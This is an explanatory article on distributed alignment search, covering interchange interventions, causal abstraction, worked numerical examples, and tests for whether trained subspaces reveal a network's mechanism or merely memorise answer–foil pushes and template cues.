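# Testing whether learned subspace interventions find a mechanism or memorise answers

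## How a learned subspace intervention works and what it is meant to show

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is an interpretability method for testing a hypothesis about the algorithm behind a neural network's behaviour. For example, a language model might determine whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and then pick a verb to match. DAS searches for the part of the network's internal state that plays the role of "subject number" in this algorithm. To test a candidate, the researcher copies that part from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another and checks whether the verb changes as the hypothesis predicts. Because DAS is trained to find a part that produces this change, researchers have asked whether it locates something the network uses or only learns to produce the right verbs.

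### A pair of sentences

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark of 29 tasks from short English templates. One of the tasks contains this pair:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

The sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The plural "senators" is a distractor, since a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the first sentence wrong.

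The first sentence is the base input, whose run the intervention changes, and the second is the source input, whose run supplies the state to be copied. The answer is "are", the token (roughly, the word) that the intervention should produce. The foil is "is", which the model favours without the intervention. Swapping the two sentences gives another usable pair, with the answer and foil also swapped.

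A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text in layers, and after each layer it holds one vector of numbers for every token position. The vector has 896 entries in a small model such as Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4,096 in the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. A site is a layer together with one or more positions. Arora and colleagues point out that information about the subject can reach the verb only by passing through some of the vectors at every layer, so it should be possible to find that information at every layer.

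### Causal models and interchange interventions

The guess about the algorithm is expressed as a causal model, which is a set of variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. Three variables are enough for the pair above: the sentence, the subject's number and the verb. One mechanism determines the number from the sentence, and another selects the verb from the number. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value. If we set the number to plural while the sentence remains "The author near the senators", this causal model outputs "are".

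An interchange intervention fixes part of a computation to the value it has on a second input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this operation into a general method for analysing networks and explains it with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis, expressed as a causal model, is that the network first adds the first two digits and then adds the third. If the causal model runs on (1, 2, 3) but its intermediate sum is replaced with the one from (4, 5, 6), it outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself. To test the network in the same way, the researcher picks a location that might hold the intermediate sum, records the vector there during the run on (4, 5, 6), and writes it into the same location during the run on (1, 2, 3). If the network also outputs 12, the location has behaved as the intermediate sum should. Many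 papers call the same operation activation patching.

The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network when the two kinds of intervention have the same effect for every pair of inputs and every variable with its assigned location. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory. It requires an alignment that assigns each variable a part of the network and a translation from states of that part into values of the variable. When researchers build this translation from interchange interventions, it covers only states that some input produces. An arbitrary vector written into the network therefore has no meaning in the causal model, which cannot be used to predict its effect.

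All this takes more work than training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from the network's states, but a probe can succeed on information that the network does not use. Geiger and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input (i, j, k), the first unit holds i + j, the second holds i + j + k and the third holds k, and the output depends only on the second. A probe recovers i + j from the first unit without error, yet overwriting that unit does not change the output. They found the same gap in a version of the language model BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly all the locations they examined, but interchange interventions singled out only a few of them.

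A successful interchange shows that the output depends on the copied state in the way the causal model predicts. The 2021 study searched for the best location among a limited set of whole vectors above particular words, without first transforming those vectors.

### What DAS trains

Searching by hand is difficult because there are far too many candidate locations to try, and because a variable may be spread across many neurons instead of having its own group. It may lie along a direction in the state, which is a weighted combination of neurons, while other variables lie along other combinations of the same neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to deal with both problems. DAS takes its training objective from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021),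 which used it to make a network follow a given causal model. DAS leaves the network unchanged and uses the objective to find the alignment.

For a single variable the procedure runs as follows.

1. Freeze all the network's weights. Choose a site and a rank k, the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Set up a matrix P with k columns, each as long as the state at the site. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. At rank one, P is a single direction. Its starting value is random.
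3. For each training pair, run the base and the source, and record their states h_b and h_s at the site. Replace the base state by the patched state h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).
4. Let the network continue from the patched state to its output. Compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p(answer), where the answer is whatever the causal model outputs under the matching intervention.
5. Adjust P by gradient descent to lower the loss. The gradient passes back through the later layers, but P is the only thing that changes.
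6. Evaluate the finished P on pairs that played no part in training. In CausalGym each task has 400 training pairs and 100 others for the test.

In step 3, Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) measures how far the two states differ along each of the k directions, and multiplying by P turns these k numbers back into a full-length vector. Adding that vector to the base state replaces its coordinates inside the subspace with the source's and leaves its component orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. The 2023 paper describes this operation as rotating the state, swapping some of its coordinates for the source's, and rotating back. In that paper, the rotation is the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses a state so that parts of it can match variables of the causal model.

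### One interchange in numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate DAS with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. The neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

which is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, and this gives the right result on all four inputs. The causal model has a variable for each input and outputs "true" if both are true. The question is where the network holds the variable for x₁.

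For the base input (0, 1), the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.20, which means "false". If the variable for x₁ is copied from a source in which x₁ = 1, the causal model keeps x₂ = 1 from the base and predicts "true". Copying the first neuron from the source (1, 1), whose hidden state is (0.60, 1.28), changes the base's hidden state to (0.60, 0.94) and the output to −0.26. This still means "false", so the first neuron does not hold x₁.

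We can instead patch along d = (0.94, 0.34), the direction in which the state moves when x₁ changes. This time the source is (1, 0), with state (0.94, 0.34). The source state minus the base state is (1.28, −0.60), and the component of this difference along d is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00. The patched state is the base state plus 1.00 times d, or (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, which means "true", as predicted. The table shows the remaining combinations for the same base.

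| Source | Prediction for x₁ alone | Copy first neuron | Copy along d | Copy whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | true | −0.26, false | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |
| (1, 0) | true | 0.08, true | 0.08, true | −0.52, false |

Copying the whole state from (1, 0) also copies the source's x₂ = 0, so "false" is the correct result for the copied state. In a network this small, researchers can read the direction off the weights, but in a language model they don't know it in advance and have to find it by gradient descent.

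### From four objects to Alpaca

The first full experiment with DAS used a task called hierarchical equality. The input consists of four objects, each a random vector, and the correct output is "true" if the first two objects and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network with three hidden layers until it made no errors, then tested whether it first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. The task suits interchange interventions well because copying part of the source state can give an output that copying all of it could not. The base (A, B, C, D) and the source (E, E, F, F) are both true, but copying only the source's left relation into the base produces an equal left pair and an unequal right pair, so the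 causal model predicts "false".

They measured the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the causal model agree. Chance is 0.50. For the causal model with both relations, DAS reached 1.00 in the first layer of a 16-neuron network when each relation had eight dimensions, which together fill the layer. With one dimension per relation, it reached 0.88. By the third layer, accuracy had fallen to chance. In the first layer, a search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, and the closest neuron-by-neuron version of the trained rotation reached 0.73. A rival causal model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, stayed near 0.50 in every first-layer setting, although it also solves the task perfectly in principle. They also trained a second rotation inside the subspace for left equality to test whether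 that subspace stored the objects themselves, and again got about 0.50.

The rival model's failure counts in favour of DAS, because the same training on the same network could not produce agreement with an algorithm that the network apparently does not follow. This evidence is limited because the network was tiny, which restricted what the search could find, and because the accuracies in the published table are the best of three runs on the training pairs, although the paper describes a separate set of 19,200 test pairs.

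DAS in this form still needs a rank chosen by hand. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced a few months later, learns it. The method rotates the entire state with a trained matrix R and gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, collected in a mask M. The patched state is

R⁻¹[(1 − M) ∘ Rh_b + M ∘ Rh_s],

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A weight of 1 takes a coordinate from the source, 0 keeps the base's, and anything in between blends them. The weights are not free one by one. Two trainable boundaries mark where the variable's block of coordinates begins and ends, and each weight is a product of two sigmoids, smooth steps from 0 to 1, one at each boundary. A temperature that falls during training sharpens the steps, so that the weights end up close to 0 or 1, and for evaluation the researchers round them.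 The number of ones is the rank.

Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a language model that others had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and Alpaca did so correctly 85% of the time. The study compared four causal models, all of which solve the task without error, so that the outputs of an ideal solver could not tell them apart:

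| Intermediate variable or variables | Highest interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 |
| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper? | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the interval | 0.70 |
| The interval itself | 0.72 |

Random rotations gave about 0.50 for the two models at the top of the table and 0.60 for the two at the bottom, so the real gap is wider than the gap in raw scores. Successful alignments used only 5 to 10% of the dimensions for each variable. Wu and colleagues concluded from these results that Alpaca solves the task by checking boundaries. Their rotation had 16.8 million trainable entries, compared with 4,096 for a single direction in the same model.

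### Two ways to score an intervention

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the usual score when the aim is to test a causal model. Over n pairs of base and source,

IIA = (1/n) × (number of pairs on which the patched network's output equals the causal model's output).

Causal abstraction requires an IIA of 100% over all possible inputs. A lower IIA measures how good the approximation is, and it depends on which pairs of base and source inputs are tested. The two-neuron network has four possible inputs, and therefore sixteen such pairs. Copying the first neuron, which was the wrong choice, still agrees with the causal model on fifteen of them, an IIA of 94%. Most of that agreement comes from the twelve pairs where the causal model predicts no change from the base output. On the four pairs where it does predict a change, copying the neuron gives the right output for three. The 2021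 study by Geiger and colleagues guarded against this inflation by concentrating on pairs where the intervention should alter the output.

CausalGym uses a score that records size as well as direction. Write p for the network's probabilities on the base input and p′ for those after the patch. The log odds ratio is

log [ p(foil) / p(answer) × p′(answer) / p′(foil) ].

An equivalent and often easier form uses z, the log odds of the answer over the foil, which equals the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the network gives the two tokens. The log odds ratio is z after the patch minus z before it. Suppose a model completing "The author near the senators" gives "is" a probability of 0.80 and "are" 0.05. After the patch, it gives "is" 0.20 and "are" 0.40. The log odds of "are" over "is" rise from −2.77 to 0.69, so the log odds ratio is 3.47. A value of zero would mean that the patch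 had no effect on the choice between the two verbs.

For a pair like this one, IIA counts a success once z passes the threshold where "are" overtakes "is", and a stronger push adds nothing. The log odds ratio, however, keeps growing, and the cross-entropy loss that trains P keeps falling as the answer's probability rises towards one.

### Fixed points for comparison

A log odds ratio of 3.47 is hard to judge by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure such effects against two quantities that involve no training. One is the total effect T, the change in z when the whole input is replaced by the source:

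T = z(source) − z(base).

In the verb task, the answer is the source's own next token, so T is the change that a perfect intervention would produce. This makes the task less demanding than hierarchical equality, because any intervention that makes the network behave as it does on the source will pass.

The other quantity is G, the effect of whole-state patching, which copies the source's entire state at a site. This is the case where P spans all the dimensions, so nothing is learned. G must equal T at the readout, which is the last block's output at the last position, because the network computes the next token from that state alone. G must also equal T when all positions of a full layer are patched, if the two inputs have the same length and line up. At a single position in the middle of a network, G can differ from T because later layers still read the base's states at the other positions.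 In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, two words carry the sentiment of a film review, and patching the state at either word at an early layer moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. Directions trained by DAS often move the output further than whole-state patching does, even though they change only part of the state.

Researchers also compare DAS with directions they choose without running the intervention. They use each direction as the single column of P in the same formula.

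- **Difference of means** takes the average state over the inputs of one class, such as sentences with singular subjects, and subtracts the average over the other class.
- **A linear probe** supplies the weight vector of a classifier that predicts the class from the state.
- **Principal component analysis** supplies the direction along which the states vary most, without looking at the class labels.

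A probe is trained, but only on the states and their labels. Like the other two, it doesn't use the network's response to a patch.

### The evidence and the training signal

Studies from 2026 still take high scores as evidence about the network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* takes a high IIA to mean that the causal hypothesis is "faithfully implemented". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, which trains one-dimensional DAS directions as CausalGym does, interprets higher odds as higher causal efficacy. The formal theory appears to support these interpretations because the abstraction holds if the network and the causal model agree under every matching intervention, regardless of how the researcher found the alignment.

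But no experiment covers every intervention, and agreement on a sample is weaker evidence when the alignment was chosen to produce it. In the digit-adding example, a researcher picks a location first, and the network's output can then show that the choice was wrong. DAS instead uses the outputs to pick the location. It can adjust thousands or millions of numbers to find any change to the state that makes the remaining layers give the desired token. Wu and colleagues encountered this problem when they found a subspace in a randomly initialised network that shifted probability to the words "dog" and "give".

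Suppose a trained direction turns "is" into "are" on a hundred new sentences from the template that supplied its training pairs. The direction may encode the subject's number, which later layers use to select the verb. Or training may have found a direction that makes "are" more likely than "is" but that the network never uses when it runs without the intervention. Either kind of direction would get the same score on those hundred sentences, so a further test is needed to tell them apart.

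## How a trained subspace could memorise answers and foils

A direction is a memorisation artefact if intervening on it changes the network's output from "is" to "are" but the network doesn't use it in its own computation. Training can produce such a direction in at least three ways, which differ in what the direction encodes from the training pairs and therefore in the kind of new data it fails on.

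An approximation from Tanyel and Ayvaz makes the differences easier to see. Write Δ for h_s − h_b, the difference between the source and base states at the site, and d for a single trained direction of length one. The patch adds to the base state the part of Δ that lies along d. Let w be the gradient of z, the log odds of the answer over the foil, which lists how fast z rises with each coordinate of the state. To first order, meaning that we ignore any curvature in the later layers' response, the patch changes z by

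(w·d)(d·Δ).

The factor d·Δ measures how far the two states differ along d, and w·d measures how strongly the later layers respond to movement along d. Whole-state patching changes z by w·Δ, which does not involve d. The network and the inputs fix w and Δ, so training adjusts only d, but it can reach a d that makes the product of d·Δ and w·d large for reasons unrelated to the hypothesised variable.

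### Three things a direction can learn

In a pair lookup, d·Δ has the right sign on each training pair for reasons specific to that pair. Replacing "author" with "authors" changes the state in one way, replacing "minister" with "ministers" changes it in another, and d contains a small component for each. It contains nothing common to plural subjects, so its effect on unfamiliar nouns averages out to about zero. Testing on new pairs usually exposes a lookup, but the new pairs must differ enough from the training pairs. Arora and colleagues started from test suites with fewer than 50 items each and generated many more pairs by recombining words from different items in one template. Their test pairs do not overlap with their training pairs, but the same noun can occur in both sets, so a lookup that responds to single nouns would work on the test pairs too.

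In an answer–foil push, d combines a feature that separates the two classes of input with a component that moves the output from "is" to "are". Any separating feature will do, such as the -s ending of most English plurals. If the state at the site retains a trace of that ending, the trace can trigger the push even if the later layers don't use it. Such a push works for nouns that never occurred in training, because they too end in -s. It fails when the choice is between "sing" and "sings", because w is then the gradient for that pair of tokens while d still moves the output from "is" to "are". Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a test on held-out pairs filters out whatever depends on particular training entities, but not a shift common to every entity.

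Template reliance arises because training fits d to one sentence frame. Each CausalGym task uses one template, and the patch always falls on the last token of the same region. The words that base and source share contribute little to Δ, but they remain in the base run and affect how the later layers respond to the patch. A direction at the word "near" may work only because the verb always follows three words later. It could fail with a longer phrase before the verb, even though the answers are still "is" and "are". In their study of Alpaca, Wu and colleagues worried that an alignment may overfit to a fixed set of contexts, because irrelevant context can change what a language model does.

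The table gives the expected result when only one thing changes at a time.

| What the subspace has learned | New words | New sentence frame | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair lookup | Fails | Uncertain | Fails |
| Answer–foil push | Works | Works if the trigger is still present | Fails |
| Template reliance | Works | Fails | May work |
| A variable that the network uses | Works | Works if the network uses the same variable there | Works if the network uses the same variable there |

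Real directions may well be mixtures, since d can have components of every kind at once.

### Counting free parameters

How much a subspace could memorise depends on how many free parameters it has. A matrix P with k columns of length D has kD entries, but they are not all free. Requiring the columns to have length one and be at right angles to each other removes k(k + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Another k(k − 1)/2 have no effect, because rotating the columns within the subspace they span leaves PPᵀ, and therefore the patch, unchanged. That leaves k(D − k) free parameters, which is largest when the subspace takes up half the dimensions.

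Training sets are usually small by comparison. Arora and colleagues used 400 pairs per task for every Pythia model they tested, and those models' states range from 128 to 4,096 dimensions. *What's in a Name?* (2026) trains a single direction to control how a model interprets parts of drug names. It uses 1,024 pairs per pass but draws a new sample each time, so a lookup would have to cover a changing set. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trains eight-dimensional subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B for sums with months, weekdays and hours, using a larger set of 3,584 pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses a much larger subspace, of rank 2,137, to look for the carry in multi-digit addition. That subspace succeeded on at most 12.5% of held-out pairs.

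| Study | Dimensions D | Rank k | Free parameters | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, smallest model | 128 | 1 | 127 | 400 |
| Arora and colleagues, largest model | 4,096 | 1 | 4,095 | 400 |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | 4,096 | 8 | 32,704 | 3,584 |
| Dalton | 4,096 | 2,137 | 4,186,383 | 1,024 |

Three of the four rows have more free parameters than pairs, and the last row has about four thousand per pair. An ordinary regression with that many coefficients could fit almost any labels.

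DAS has less freedom than the count suggests, because the edit PPᵀΔ is always a projection of Δ, the difference between two states. The edit is never longer than Δ, so identical states produce no edit. At any rank, the edit's component perpendicular to Δ is at most half as long as Δ. The edit is also linear in Δ, so if one pair's difference is the sum of two other pairs' differences, its edit is the sum of their edits, whatever its label.

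These limits matter for a more general objection to causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that DAS studies usually treat an alignment map with a low training loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. It also warns that any network aligns with any algorithm if the map can be any invertible function. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) guards against this problem partly by using the linear, orthonormal form of DAS. But a linear subspace that meets the training objective may still be an expressive fit rather than the model's mechanism, so the paper reports only the margin over non-mechanistic baselines and also tests whether the subspace transfers.

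### Arbitrary labels in four dimensions

A small example shows how a projection can fit labels that have no meaning in the network. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose a state has four coordinates and z, here the log odds of "dog" over "give", depends only on the third, so w = (0, 0, 1, 0). Pair A changes the state by (1, 0, 0, 0) and pair B changes it by (0, 1, 0, 0). We arbitrarily decide that pair A should produce "dog" and pair B should produce "give". Neither pair changes the third coordinate, so copying the whole state has no effect on z.

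Suppose we now patch along the unit vector d = (1/2, −1/2, 0.707, 0), for which w·d is 0.707. The effect on each pair is the product of d·Δ and w·d. For pair A, d·Δ is 1/2, so the effect is +0.354. For pair B, d·Δ is −1/2, so the effect is −0.354. Both effects have the sign that the arbitrary labels require.

| Pair | Change of state Δ | Wanted token | Patch along d | Copy whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
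| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | dog | +0.354 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | give | −0.354 | 0 |
| A reversed | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | give | −0.354 | 0 |
| B reversed | (0, −1, 0, 0) | dog | +0.354 | 0 |
| New pair | (0, 0, 0, 1) | either | 0 | 0 |

Changing the signs of the first two coordinates of d fits any other assignment of the two words to A and B. This depends on copying only part of the difference Δ. For pair A, the part along d raises the third coordinate by 0.354. The patch leaves out the rest of Δ, which would lower that coordinate by the same amount. Researchers call a direction like the third coordinate dormant, because the output responds to it but the inputs do not change it.

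The new pair changes only the fourth coordinate, where d has no component, so the patch does nothing. A pure lookup behaves this way on unfamiliar data. A test pair that changed the state in the same way as pair A would still get +0.354, so recurring nouns weaken a held-out test.

### Why a shared push is stronger than a lookup

Fitting both pairs limits the effect to 0.354. With only pair A to fit, the direction (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0) would give 0.5, the most that any projection can achieve here, but pair B uses up part of d's length. If n pairs change the state along n directions at right angles to each other, the largest effect that every pair can have at once is 1/(2√n), which is 0.025 for 400 pairs and 0.016 for 1,024. A lookup can still get every sign right with that many pairs, but the effects are small.

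A higher rank does not raise this ceiling if all pairs share the same w. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a related result for the mean effect: its first-order maximum is the same at every rank below D if the pairs share one readout direction. Extra dimensions do help if w differs between pairs, which is more likely when the task has many answers. At best, each pair gets its own dimension and an effect of 0.5, and a rank of 2,137 would provide enough dimensions for 1,024 pairs. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to capacity unless we also know how much w varies between pairs.

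An answer–foil push avoids the compromise. In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. Patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinates has an effect of 1/2, although patching the whole state has an effect of 0. If every pair in a class changes the first coordinate in the same way, every pair gets the full 1/2, regardless of the number of pairs. With 400 pairs, this is twenty times the effect of a lookup.

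In a real network these figures scale with the lengths of w and Δ. In the verb example, z = −2.77 before the patch, so the patch has to add at least 2.77 for "are" to overtake "is". A shared push can do this if the product of the two lengths is about 5.5, whereas a lookup of 400 unrelated pairs would need about 111. A larger effect lowers the cross-entropy loss, so when labels follow classes consistently, training should tend to produce a push rather than a lookup. Success on held-out pairs is therefore less reassuring, because the push is also the artefact that passes this test.

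### Pairs in both directions

A cruder artefact is a constant push, which favours the same token whatever the class of the source. It can succeed if every pair requires the output to shift in the same direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a set of tasks from Kumon and Yanaka in which the base sentence always calls for "ever". On that set, any patch that makes "ever" less likely relative to the other word shifts the output in the right direction.

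The remedy is to include each pair in both directions. Arora and colleagues do this in their data, and *What's in a Name?* puts a pair and its reverse in the same training batch. When "The authors near the senators" is the base, the intervention should produce "is", so a constant push towards "are" counts against it. If the push has the same size in both directions, its effects average to zero.

However, swapping base and source does not reveal a lookup. The swap flips the sign of Δ, and therefore of the edit PPᵀΔ. The wanted token also switches, so whatever the subspace learned about pair A is also right for the reversed pair, as the table for the four-dimensional example shows. An answer–foil push reverses in the same way.

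Reversed pairs also make a training set look larger than it is. CausalGym's 400 training pairs are 200 pairs in two directions. At the readout, a pair and its reverse have the same first-order effect if we take the gradient halfway between the two states, so the reversed pair adds no new condition for a lookup to satisfy. At earlier sites the two effects match only approximately, because the rest of the run comes from a different sentence in each direction.

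### When there are only two answers

Suppose every sentence in a task ends in "is" or "are", so the subject is plural exactly when the answer is "are". Two descriptions of the intervention, "set the subject's number to plural" and "make 'are' more likely than 'is'", then predict the same output for every pair, in both directions. Testing another thousand pairs from the same task would not show which description is right.

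Several common tasks have this form. Among those that Tanyel and Ayvaz assembled, the choice between "any" and "some" involves one pair of tokens, and so does a task on whether a city is in Asia or Europe. One number-agreement task has nine pairs, such as "have" and "was", and a task that asks which of two people received something has 43, because it draws on twenty names. More answers make it harder, but not impossible, for a single push to work for every pair. A direction could raise the logits of "are", "were" and "have" together if the output layer treats plural verbs alike.

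A task with only two possible answers can still guard against memorisation if the variable does not determine the answer by itself. Hierarchical equality has only "true" and "false" as outputs, but the result of copying "the left pair is equal" depends on the base's right pair, so an intervention that always pushed towards "true" would be wrong about half the time. The price task for Alpaca has a similar safeguard, since the answer is "yes" only if the price is both above the lower bound and below the upper one. CausalGym's tasks have no second condition like this, because the answer is always the source's next token.

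The distinction is also hard to draw near the output, where the model's state may already represent the next word more than the variable that determines it. When Wu and colleagues changed Alpaca's answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", the alignment weakened in the last few layers at the final position. They took this as a sign that the variable and the output words merge late in the network.

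### Interventions that install behaviour

The arithmetic above shows what a projection could do in principle, and there is also practical evidence that trained low-rank interventions can make a frozen network behave in new ways. This evidence comes from representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced to adapt a language model to a task by training edits to its internal states. The paper calls DAS "highly expressive" and gives this as a reason to try subspace interventions for controlling models.

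Its main version, LoReFT, keeps the DAS patch but does without a source input. DAS takes the new coordinates, Pᵀh_s, from a real source run. LoReFT computes them from the base state with a trained linear function, Wh_b + c, so the edited state is

h_b + P(Wh_b + c − Pᵀh_b).

Training adjusts P, W and c until the frozen layers above give the desired output. LoReFT, which makes such edits at several layers and positions, outperformed every other fine-tuning method compared on a set of eight commonsense reasoning tasks. It trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard method that learns low-rank changes to the weights.

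Those scores do not prove that the edits added anything new, since the frozen model may already have contained the relevant knowledge and needed help only with the format. Random associations are better evidence, because the model would not have learned them in pretraining. In a memorisation test in *ReFT*, a rank-one intervention could store up to 256 random input–output pairs. By the formula in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a rank-one edit of this kind has 8,193 trained parameters in a model with 4,096 dimensions, about twice as many as a single DAS direction.

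The figure of 256 does not carry over to DAS, because the constant c lets LoReFT make the same change to every input, and nothing ties the size of its edit to the difference between two real states. A DAS edit is zero when base and source are the same and cannot exceed their difference. ReFT does show that the layers above an edit will turn a small trained change into outputs that the network had no mechanism for producing. It is unclear how much of this effect remains when edits are restricted to projections, and control tasks with arbitrary labels are one way to measure it.

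### What the network itself has memorised

This concern does not apply to facts that the network learned before anyone trained a subspace. For example, the base prompt might be "Rome is a city in the continent of" and the source prompt the same sentence about Yishui, a county in China. If patching changes the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", the network may well be using a memorised fact about Yishui. That recall is part of the network's mechanism, and a causal model can include it. A subspace that carries the continent from one run to the other would be a genuine finding even if the network stores every city as a separate entry.

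The artefact arises when the association is in P. Removing P leaves the network's information about where Yishui is, but removes any link between Yishui and "dog" that exists only in P. Memorisation by the model and memorisation by the subspace also need different checks. Dalton compared the four- and six-digit addition problems with the model's public post-training data and found little exact overlap. This makes it less likely that the model memorised those sums during post-training, but it doesn't show whether the subspace memorised its 1,024 training pairs. Checking that required the 64 pairs kept out of the subspace's training.

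## Transfer to new prompts, new answers and new tasks

DAS studies usually test a learned subspace on pairs left out of training. The strength of the evidence from a good score depends on how those pairs differ from the training pairs. The difference can range from a small change, such as a familiar noun in a new combination, to a large one, such as a different task with different answers.

### Six held-out tests

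The table lists six changes, roughly from weakest to strongest, for a direction trained on pairs like "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators".

| What is new | Example | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the same template | A training noun in a new combination | A lookup of whole pairs | A lookup of single nouns, an answer–foil push, template reliance |
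| Entities | "pilot" and "pilots", which never occurred in training | Any pair lookup | An answer–foil push, template reliance |
| Template | "The author who met the senators" | Reliance on one sentence frame | A push whose trigger, such as an -s ending, is still present |
| Answer and foil | "sings" and "sing" | A push between "is" and "are" | A push towards plural verbs in general, template reliance |
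| Answer format | "one" or "several", in reply to a question about the authors | A push towards plural verbs | A push towards any word with a plural meaning |
| Task or modality | "himself" or "themselves", or the same sentence in an image | Reliance on details of the training task | A push towards outputs that both tasks share |

The order is approximate because each test changes one thing. For example, new verbs in the old template do not test for template reliance, and a new template with the old verbs does not test for a push. Changing several things at once makes the test stronger but a failure harder to explain.

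Many published tests are of the weakest kind. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for example, draws 4,096 random pairs of prompts for each task and randomly holds out 512 for testing. The weekday task has only seven days, so the test pairs reuse days from training. A stricter split would keep one weekday out of training.

### Keeping the test pairs out of the choices

A test set is less useful if researchers also use it to choose the layer, position or rank. Suppose a network has 36 layers, an intervention at any of them has a true accuracy of 50%, and the test set has 64 pairs. Each layer's score would have a standard error of about 6 points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 36 layers would score about 63% on average. In practice the layers are tested on the same pairs, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but the chosen layer's score is still biased upwards.

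The remedy is to make these choices on other data. For whole-state patching, Dalton compared layers and lengths of text on a development set, then scored the chosen setting on 64 separate pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tuned its training settings on weekdays, then applied them unchanged to months, hours and plain addition. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* picked the layer for one model in an earlier scan. For two others, it followed a rule of thumb and intervened a little over halfway through the network.

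A small test set also gives an imprecise score. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

to either side. With 64 pairs and an accuracy of 50%, this is 12 points, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 38% to 62%. With 512 pairs it is about 4 points. Dalton's DAS subspaces, also tested on 64 held-out pairs, produced the predicted sum on 1.6% of them for an early post-training checkpoint and on 12.5% for the final one, which is one pair and eight pairs. An interval suited to small proportions (Wilson's) runs from 0.3% to 8% for the early checkpoint and from 6% to 23% for the final one. These data are enough to establish that both subspaces fail on most pairs, but they leave the size of the difference between the checkpoints uncertain.

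### New pairings and new subjects

Pair lookups are the easiest artefact to rule out. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) used multiple-choice questions to examine how much the choice of training pairs matters. One base prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks for their colour, and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The variable is the position of the correct option. If the correct option in the source is fourth, the patched network should answer "A", the base's fourth label, whatever label the source uses. This makes it hard to succeed by copying the source's answer.

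Their method trains a low-rank subspace as DAS does, but the target can be the probabilities that the frozen network gives to the four positions when it runs on the source, instead of a causal model's answer. To measure what carefully constructed pairs contribute, they shuffled which source accompanied which base and kept the prompts, the rank and the number of training steps the same. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell by 0.07 points (from 89.94% to 89.87%) when the target came from the network, and by 1.34 points (from 91.40% to 90.06%) when it came from the causal model.

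The result therefore depends little on a particular pairing. Shuffling the pairs is a weaker test than a control with arbitrary labels, because each shuffled pair still had a correct target and a real variable to find. At this one site, the number of different source prompts mattered more than how they were paired. When Muratore and Mathis drew every source from the same 108 prompts that served as bases, accuracy dropped to 84.24%. With 383 distinct prompts, it rose to 90.84%.

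A subspace can also succeed on new entities without being specific to the variable. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) gives an example. Its prompts make a false claim and then ask about it. One version says that the grass is "definitely purple", another that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is, and both then ask what colour the grass is. The model answers "purple" more often after the confident version, and Shih, Winnicki and Cao look for directions in the state that account for this difference.

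These directions are differences of means between confident and doubtful prompts whose claim is true, and are not trained by DAS. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Shih and colleagues added up to three more directions to the one at each layer, taken from the main ways in which confident and doubtful versions of the false claims differ. They fitted the directions on 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 others. Swapping a single coordinate per layer shifted the answers by 33% of the natural difference between the two versions, and swapping four shifted them by 84%.

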